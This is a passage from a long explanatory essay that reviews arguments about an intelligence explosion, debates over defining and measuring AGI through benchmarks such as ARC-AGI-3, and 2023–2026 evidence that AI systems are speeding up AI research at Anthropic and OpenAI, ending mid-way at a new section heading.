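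His main evidence for the explosion came from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had apparently not become exponentially harder to evolve. People also developed agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge or redesign their brains, something an AI could do to its own.

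The evolutionary evidence bears on only one of the two effects that make up p. It suggests that the next improvement was not much harder to reach than the last, but it can't show how much faster a better mind finds improvements, because evolution works without a designer. The years that evolution took are also a rough measure of difficulty, as Good's lizard example showed. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and presented the returns as an open problem that needed formal models.

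### Hanson's many firms

The economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008 and disagreed mainly about who would do the improving. He argued that innovation consists of many small advances, made by different people and then sold, copied or passed on. If a project that does 1 per cent of the world's AI research doubles its productivity, the world's total rises by 1 per cent, and rivals soon learn the project's methods. He therefore expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, as it did after farming and industry spread, without one machine taking over.

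The process is gradual in the sense that no one suddenly gets far ahead, but it could still be fast. Yudkowsky cites 1998 work in which Hanson predicted that an economy able to run copies of human minds on computers would take between a month and a year to double in size. If it doubled every month, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year.

EURISKO's history supports Hanson's view. Its most general methods rarely produced anything useful, and nearly all its successes depended on detailed knowledge of one field. If intelligence is mostly a large stock of such knowledge, then no single redesign will make a machine better at everything, and a project that trades with others will beat one that works alone.

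The best reply is that a machine might not need to trade. Suppose one project starts 10 per cent ahead of its rival and neither learns from the other. With p = 0.5 in the growth equation, the lead shrinks to about 5 per cent after 20 years, and with p = 1 it stays at 10 per cent. With p = 1.5, the leader is three and a half times as capable as its rival after 18 years, and its capability reaches infinity about a year earlier. Whether one project widens its lead therefore also depends on p, unless knowledge leaks fast enough to prevent this. Hanson had good historical grounds for expecting leaks, but most of his examples concern people, who change jobs and talk. A machine's owners might find it easier to keep its discoveries secret.

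### Thorstad's objections

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, set out the fullest case against the argument. Thorstad disputed the claim that self-improvement would keep accelerating until machines were far beyond human ability. He did not claim that machines could never surpass people.

He argued first that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues had shown in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence against Solomonoff's second equation. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, 18 times as many would have cut Solomonoff's doubling time from four years to less than three months.

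But the same figures suggest that diminishing returns would weaken the loop without stopping it, provided that researchers are all it needs. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold over the period, while research effort rose 18-fold. That works out at about 1.6 times as many researchers for each tenfold improvement. If AI systems did the research, and a tenfold improvement let the same budget run ten times as many of them, the supply of researchers would grow much faster than the number needed.

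Thorstad's point about bottlenecks puts that condition in doubt. Physical delays limit this loop, as they did Good's. If thinking takes 80 per cent of the time needed to make a better system, doing it a thousand times faster speeds up the whole process only about fivefold. Chip research needs factories and test equipment as well as ideas, so the favourable figures for diminishing returns don't remove this problem.

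People do respond to bottlenecks by working on them directly, so a defender can reasonably hope that a clever designer will do the same, for example by replacing experiments with simulations or by concentrating on software, which needs no factory. This is not a general solution, because a simulation is only as good as the knowledge behind it. Lenat had noticed the same limit, writing that a program that explores a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

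Finally, Thorstad thought the evidence was much too weak for so large a claim. Growth that keeps accelerating through many multiples is rare, and he found that arguments such as Chalmers's extrapolated from a few observations about people to far beyond the human range. He also pointed out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, in chess for instance. That comparison depends on the scale, however. Each extra 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. No one has shown which kind of scale suits the ability to design AI.

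Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is fair to Good, who called the explosion unquestionable, but it has less force against someone who says only that an explosion might happen. The loop also does not have to accelerate forever to matter. In the right-hand column of the table, if p fell below 1 after 19 years, the machines would already be 400 times as capable as at the start. Thorstad's objections therefore leave a short burst of very rapid progress quite possible.

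### Good's gaps after half a century

This work filled some of the gaps in Good's argument. Solomonoff showed that the self-improvement loop could start with machines no cleverer than people, so Good's enormous first step to an ultraintelligent machine was unnecessary. Chalmers added the missing premise about how people must build the first machine. Between them, Chalmers and Yudkowsky replaced the vague claim that machines would design better machines with a condition on returns that is either true or false.

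Researchers named other gaps but did little to fill them. "Proportionality thesis", "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and "bottlenecks" all describe things that would have to be measured, and for most of this period there was nothing to measure them on. EURISKO was the only well-known serious attempt at a program that could improve its own methods, and its gains did not build up. Chalmers listed a machine's possible lack of motivation among the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion, but could not say how likely it was. Solomonoff's whole timetable depended on a general theory of problem solving, which never arrived in the form he expected. Researchers began to use real data to estimate the returns only when AI systems started to do a noticeable share of AI research.

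## How general today's AI systems are, 2020 to 2026

Solomonoff expected a general theory of problem solving to come before general machines, and Simon and Newell hoped to find general methods by studying how people think. Engineers later made more progress by training very large neural networks to predict text. A single network trained this way could attempt almost any task a user could describe in words.

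### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, a program checks which token follows and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learns, to make that token more probable. It does this for hundreds of billions of tokens. Nobody labels the grammar or lists facts, but learning both improves the model's predictions. A model continuing a story after "The box was in the pen" will do better if it has learned that toy boxes fit in playpens and not in fountain pens.

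OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion weights, was the first convincing demonstration that one network could do many different tasks without further training for each. To get a translation, a user typed a few English sentences with their French versions, then a new English sentence, and the model continued the pattern. The same network answered quiz questions and did arithmetic. Given a few examples, it added two-digit numbers perfectly, three-digit numbers correctly about 80 per cent of the time and four-digit numbers about 25 per cent of the time. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model hadn't just memorized the answers. But a person who can add three-digit numbers can also add four-digit ones, so GPT-3 hadn't fully learned the general method of addition.

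Predicting text was only the first stage of training. A model with no other training may respond to a question with more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. From 2022, companies also trained their models on good responses to instructions and on people's rankings of the models' answers. Later they added extensive training on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct results. Turing had warned that rewards and punishments carry very little information, but these models get most of their information from text before the rewards are applied.

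The difference from the General Problem Solver (GPS) lies mainly in what people have to do for each new task:

| | GPS | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| People supply once | The search procedure | The network's design, a huge amount of text, ratings and practice problems |
| People supply for each task | The possible states and actions, and a ranked table of differences | An instruction, sometimes with examples |
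| The program learns | Very little | Grammar, facts and ways of solving problems |
| What can carry over to a new task | The search procedure | Anything the network has learned |

Dreyfus thought that deciding what matters in a problem was the part that took insight. A language model can often do this from a plain description. Given the monkey-and-bananas puzzle, for example, it will suggest standing on the box to reach the bananas. However, that puzzle appears in many textbooks, so the model may have learned the solution from them. A fair test of generality needs tasks that nobody has described in advance.

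### What "AGI" means

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than these systems. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, credit Mark Gubrud with an early definition in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. The phrase did not catch on until the 2000s, when Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title.

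In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the many definitions since then by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks include everything, everything humans can do, or only the important ones.

OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. What counts as "most" depends on how one counts jobs, and the list of jobs keeps growing. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that kind of test because a narrow product like the iPhone can also make billions.

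In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure with the widest possible range:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the system's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simpler environments count for more. A perfect score in one 10-bit environment counts as much as perfect scores in 1,024 20-bit environments.

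Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could do well across such a vast range. This matters less because the formula produces a score with no pass mark and gives simple environments most of the weight. The bigger problem is that no program can calculate K in general, so nobody can work out the exact score of a person or a language model.

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this measure, a player who reaches a certain standard after ten games is far more intelligent than one who needs ten million games to reach the same standard, and Deep Blue would have scored very low.

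Hendrycks and colleagues took a more practical approach. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they test for it with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. Ten abilities count for 10 points each:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
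| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most useful result is that both models scored zero on storing memories, so neither could learn something on Monday and retain it until Friday. Companies work around this by giving the model long records to reread each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it hides the weakness and becomes impractical when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

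The totals are less informative. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and a system could score 90 while forgetting everything it is told. They also compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part. If that comparison is right, the scores should not be added together, and GPT-5's overall score should be closer to 0 than to 57.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that recent writers have weakened the term "AGI" by redefining it as economic usefulness or success on standard tests. Their criticism is sound for tests but not for economic usefulness, because Gubrud's definition was already about replacing people in practical work, and in 2005 Nilsson proposed that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid for.

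### Games without instructions

Chollet designed a test to go with his measure. Each puzzle in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20 per cent for five years, until 2024. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on its harder successor.

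The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a different kind of test, made up of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People could solve every game. The first version of the paper gave the best AI score at the March 2026 release as 0.37 per cent, and the April revision gave it as 0.5 per cent.

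Those scores depend on how efficiently a system finishes a level, as well as whether it finishes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the system needed, squared. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent. The person in the formula was the second-best of ten first-time players, so an average player would also have scored below 100. But the foundation planned to stop systems at five times the human count, and a level finished just within that limit would still earn 4 per cent. An overall score below 1 per cent therefore suggests that the systems failed to finish most levels.

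An experiment with Duke University showed how much people can contribute to a model's good score. With a hand-built harness, the software that connects a model to a test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness was designed for and 0 on an unfamiliar one. The harness's builders had done for that game roughly what Newell and his colleagues did for each of GPS's puzzles.

Scores then rose quickly without such help. On the foundation's standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. On the same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reported a score of 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the Provider Adapter.

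Astra's two scores differ mainly because of memory. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each turn. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning and condenses long histories to make them fit. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent, 34 points more than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

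The headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. In OpenAI's own tests, similar settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, so the newer model was also much better. But TNW is right that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9 with 7.8 mixes two set-ups. The closest comparisons are 62.7 with 7.8, and 99.9 with 38.3.

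Chollet's rule, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is that a harness must not contain knowledge about the test, but general settings available to every customer are fair. This seems reasonable, because the human players could remember their reasoning between moves and the adapter gives the model no information about the games. The standard score is better for comparing companies, and the adapter score for judging what the model can do. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels.

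Companies may have trained their models for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a conventional game before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra may also have had such training, since it came out five months after the public games did.

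ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change but did not call Astra AGI, and it noted that the games are small worlds with fixed rules and goals. How large the step looks also depends on the definition. By Chollet's measure, learning new games as efficiently as people do is central to intelligence. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, such puzzles count as on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 points out of 10, so even perfect performance would add at most 3 points in that category.

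### Office work and housework

Most jobs involve longer tasks and less clearly defined goals than these games. OSWorld, a test from 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as spreadsheets and web browsers. A script checks whether the files and settings end up as they should. People completed about 72 per cent of the tasks and the best system at the time about 12 per cent.

Scores on such tests mean little without knowing whether they count only finished tasks or give partial credit. If a job has ten steps and a system has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it scores 90 per cent on average with partial credit but finishes the whole job only 35 per cent of the time. The higher figure is relevant if a person will check the work and fix the mistakes, and the lower one if nobody will.

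OpenAI calls Astra the world's best model for using a computer, but Astra's results vary widely between tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* lists OpenAI's own figures, including 98 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows across several applications. At the launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did no better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had fallen in the rankings on workplace tasks from 44 occupations and did worse on customer support and on reasoning about long documents.

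AI is further behind at physical work, and many definitions of AGI now leave it out. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, limits his forecast to intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. That is a sensible way to define a product, but it sets a much easier target than Simon did when he forecast machines that could do "any work that a man can do".

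Robots have improved partly through the same method. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered, following everyday instructions such as "put the dishes in the sink". Its network had learned from about 400 hours of robots doing such housework, plus recordings of other robots and pictures and text from the web. Unlike older robots, it could cope with new homes, but it handled only a few kinds of chore and often made mistakes.

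A shortage of data is one likely reason for robots' slower progress. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 15 million hours to read the text that GPT-3 learned from. People had already written that text for other purposes, whereas somebody has to run a robot to record what its arms and hands should do. Language turned out to be easier than housework partly because so much text already existed, which adds to the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox.

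### Is anyone general?

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then leaving Meta, attacked the idea of general intelligence on a podcast in December 2025. He argued that people are highly specialized and only feel general, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Even the best chess players are poor by the standards of machines, he said, because human brains lack the memory to search a large tree of moves.

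Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that the brain is general the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that people evolved for hunting and gathering, and that it was remarkable they had invented chess at all.

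LeCun answered in the paper he wrote with Goldfeder and colleagues that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people don't notice because they cannot see their own blind spots. Arithmetic supports his claim that the fraction is tiny. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow about 10³⁰⁸ different rules for giving a yes-or-no answer, and nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists with no pattern to learn. The paper also cites a theorem that no learning method is best for every problem.

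Each side is partly right, but neither argument settles much about AI. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the same weakness as the founders' confidence in universal computers, because even a home computer from 1985 is general in that sense. LeCun is right that nothing can be good at every conceivable task, but hardly anyone wants a machine that can learn arbitrary lists. Simon and Newell avoided the problem in 1957 by limiting their prediction to the range of problems people work on. That range is large, finite and important, whether or not "general" is the best word for it.

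Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the choice of word matters, because researchers who aim to copy people will neglect useful things that people can't do. That is a fair warning about goals, but it is not a reason to think that a single system can't cover the range of human abilities.

LeCun has a separate, testable objection. He thinks language models are a dead end because they lack a "world model", which predicts the results of actions and so makes planning possible. Brown University (2026) reported him saying so in the spring, just after he raised over $1 billion for a company that takes a different approach. Astra's performance in September counts against the strong form of this claim. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of symbols and rules, and used them to plan its moves. But LeCun was mainly concerned with messy data such as video, where the next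 moment is never exactly predictable, and games on a grid are very different from that.

### "AGI has arrived"

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with Astra, but he did not define AGI. On a podcast in March, he had made the same claim about earlier systems using a very weak standard, under which an AI agent only had to create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Fortune (2026) noted that Huang said Astra was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, so he was also advertising his own product.

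Brockman was vaguer. He told reporters at Astra's launch that people might look back on this model as the moment AGI was created. His statement is very hard to prove wrong because, according to Spyglass, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

On the day Astra launched, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called it impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and said its symbolic models vindicated what he had recommended for years. But he did not think success on ARC-AGI proved that AGI had arrived. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, and said nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how robust the new ability was. After Huang's announcement, Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reported that Marcus also said that declaring AGI without first defining it muddies the debate, and that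 Astra still falls short of the usual definitions.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, but now points to ten tasks from a bet he made in 2024 with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Some of these, such as making a Nobel-calibre discovery, are beyond nearly every well-educated adult. The criticism of the bet is fair, since failing these tasks would not show that a system is below human level. But Marcus doesn't need the bet to make his case, because a model that learns nothing lasting from its work falls short of that definition, and Huang offered no evidence that Astra had overcome this limitation.

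Hassabis thinks the idea of general intelligence makes sense, but not that it has been achieved. A month after defending the idea against LeCun, he told an audience at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. By May he thought AGI was possible within five years.

### Does one success still predict another?

The founders expected human abilities to come together in one machine, and to a surprising extent they have. A single model can translate, summarize a contract, write a program, prove a theorem and learn a simple game. No one had to write separate rules for each subject, as the builders of expert systems did. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found that many different abilities rise with the computing power used in training. A model trained with far more computing power than another will probably be better at most things.

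It is much riskier to assume that a model has the other abilities of a person who can do the same task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an old open problem in mathematics, yet scored 7.8 per cent on games that ordinary members of the public could solve. OpenAI was puzzled and traced part of the gap to the harness, but even with the better settings the model scored only 38.3 per cent.

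This also explains why the standard for AGI keeps changing. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would have called today's systems AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, though he thinks they still need to learn from experience, The Decoder reported. Some of the change is probably due to reluctance to concede. But it was reasonable to look for better tests once machines had passed tests such as chess, conversation and mathematics without gaining the other abilities that usually go with them in people.

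The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in little more than five months suggests that individual weaknesses may not last, but AI systems' abilities have remained uneven. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, that Anthropic's Claude and a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with a computer-checkable proof. In the same issue, Mowshowitz described AI systems as still "remarkably bad" at writing. A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. The judgements about writing and usefulness are one writer's opinions, and mathematicians will need time to examine the proof. Together, these reports suggest that better reasoning still doesn't reliably bring other skills with it.

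## AI systems in AI research, 2023 to 2026

A machine with very uneven abilities could still start the self-improvement loop if it were good at AI research. In 2023 the loop was barely measurable, because people did nearly all the research and used chatbots for short pieces of code. By 2026 AI systems did so much of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI that both companies published figures on it.

People often conflate four developments: AI systems writing the code for AI research, running the experiments, or choosing which questions are worth studying, and the research as a whole getting faster. A company whose AI writes all its code may progress no faster than before if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

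### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a tool that lets Claude write and run code by itself. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

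Anthropic concedes that "eight times" almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not put Anthropic four years ahead, because it would never have had an engineer spend four years on them.

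Staff surveys have a different weakness, which is that respondents may overestimate their own output. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

A randomized trial from early 2025 gives good reason to distrust such estimates. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, ran the trial, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces its summary. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent of their time.

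METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less, but neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. Many developers had also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the work on which AI helped most. Neither trial measured researchers at an AI company using its strongest models, but the first showed that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up.

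### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise. The model has to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

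Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the original code is, and that nobody should expect real training to speed up as much. The comparison between models is still informative because the task stayed the same. It also shows a change since EURISKO, whose attempts to rewrite its own main procedure always caused errors.

In a harder test, also from April 2026, a group of Claude agents (AI systems that work through many-step tasks by themselves) tackled the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between how well the weak model does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent and designed every experiment themselves. They used $18,000 of computing and a combined 800 hours, about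 ten times what two people work in a week.

However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Unlike much research, both of Anthropic's tests have a requirement that a machine can check, which Ashby's intelligence-amplifier also needed.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) removed that support in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be harsh judges of other answers to a question they have already answered. Even so, the agents seem to have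 failed at judging what would count as a good answer, since they could build whatever they chose to.

OpenAI's claims fall between these results. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

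In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organization. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends an afternoon watching a training run counts as much as one that spends it finding an error nobody else could find.

### Choosing what to study

The evidence is weakest for the choice of research directions. Anthropic looked for signs of progress using 129 real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models each session up to the start of the detour and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases, and that of Mythos Preview in 64 per cent.

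Anthropic had picked moments when its researchers went wrong, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. In a repeat of the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is evidence of improvement, though only in choosing the next step of an investigation that a person had started.

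At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in August. This share may slightly understate their role in planning, since a decision takes fewer words than the program that carries it out. But OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Anthropic argues that this missing skill matters less than some people think, because great new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people choose the directions and leave the rest to AI, each of them can steer far more work. This argument is convincing as long as the company can run all the experiments its staff and agents propose. When computing power is scarce, someone has to decide which experiments to drop, and good judgement becomes more valuable.

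### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic combined these kinds of work in a single measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

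Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

The index counts a task only once Claude reaches AL4 on it, so the rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months may not reflect a sudden jump in Claude's abilities. If Claude was already doing almost enough of many tasks in February, a moderate improvement could have brought them all to AL4 together. The index also measures shares of work, and a quarter of the work might produce much more or much less than a quarter of the progress.

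Anthropic compiled the figures from internal messages and documents, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method. An error that stays the same from month to month would distort the figures themselves more than their trend, but the trend would also be wrong if newer models rate AI work more generously than older ones did.

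### Is AI progress getting faster?

Until November 2026, there was little public evidence that overall progress was accelerating. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's average of about 14 since September 2024. Scores had risen quickly for two years, but with no obvious acceleration as AI did more of the research.

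In a September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam found no acceleration in the public results and read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. If AI had multiplied researchers' output several times over, he had good reason to expect some sign of it in the models they released.

Anthropic's own claims were also cautious. In its Risk Report for August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A doubling matters because Anthropic has committed to precautions for when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its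 AI development. The technical report released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September still found no sustained doubling due to AI.

Outsiders had few ways to check such statements. METR (2026) had reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. The reviewers criticized a staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

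Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data from August to October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

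This is consistent with the steady rise in the public index. Some of the steepest gains came from three unreleased models, which Epoch could not test. A company that starts out behind can also double its own pace without changing how fast the best score among all companies rises.

METR was confident that the change did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up in October to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

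These numbers leave it unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its own line. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the line. On the central estimates, she is right only if all the progress counts, not just AI's contribution. The margins of error are wide enough that she could be right or wrong under either way of counting.

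METR's report is the best independent evidence so far, but readers cannot check most of it. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the response of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions but defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That may well be true, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement as a result.

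Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports some of METR's own reservations. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other kinds of work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison, which would make an ordinary pace look faster than normal.

The report's measured result can also be compared with people's impressions. In October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence. But the answers could be accurate even if AI only doubled the overall speed of work. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole job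 takes half as long. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is based on the same arithmetic.

### When a loop feeds itself

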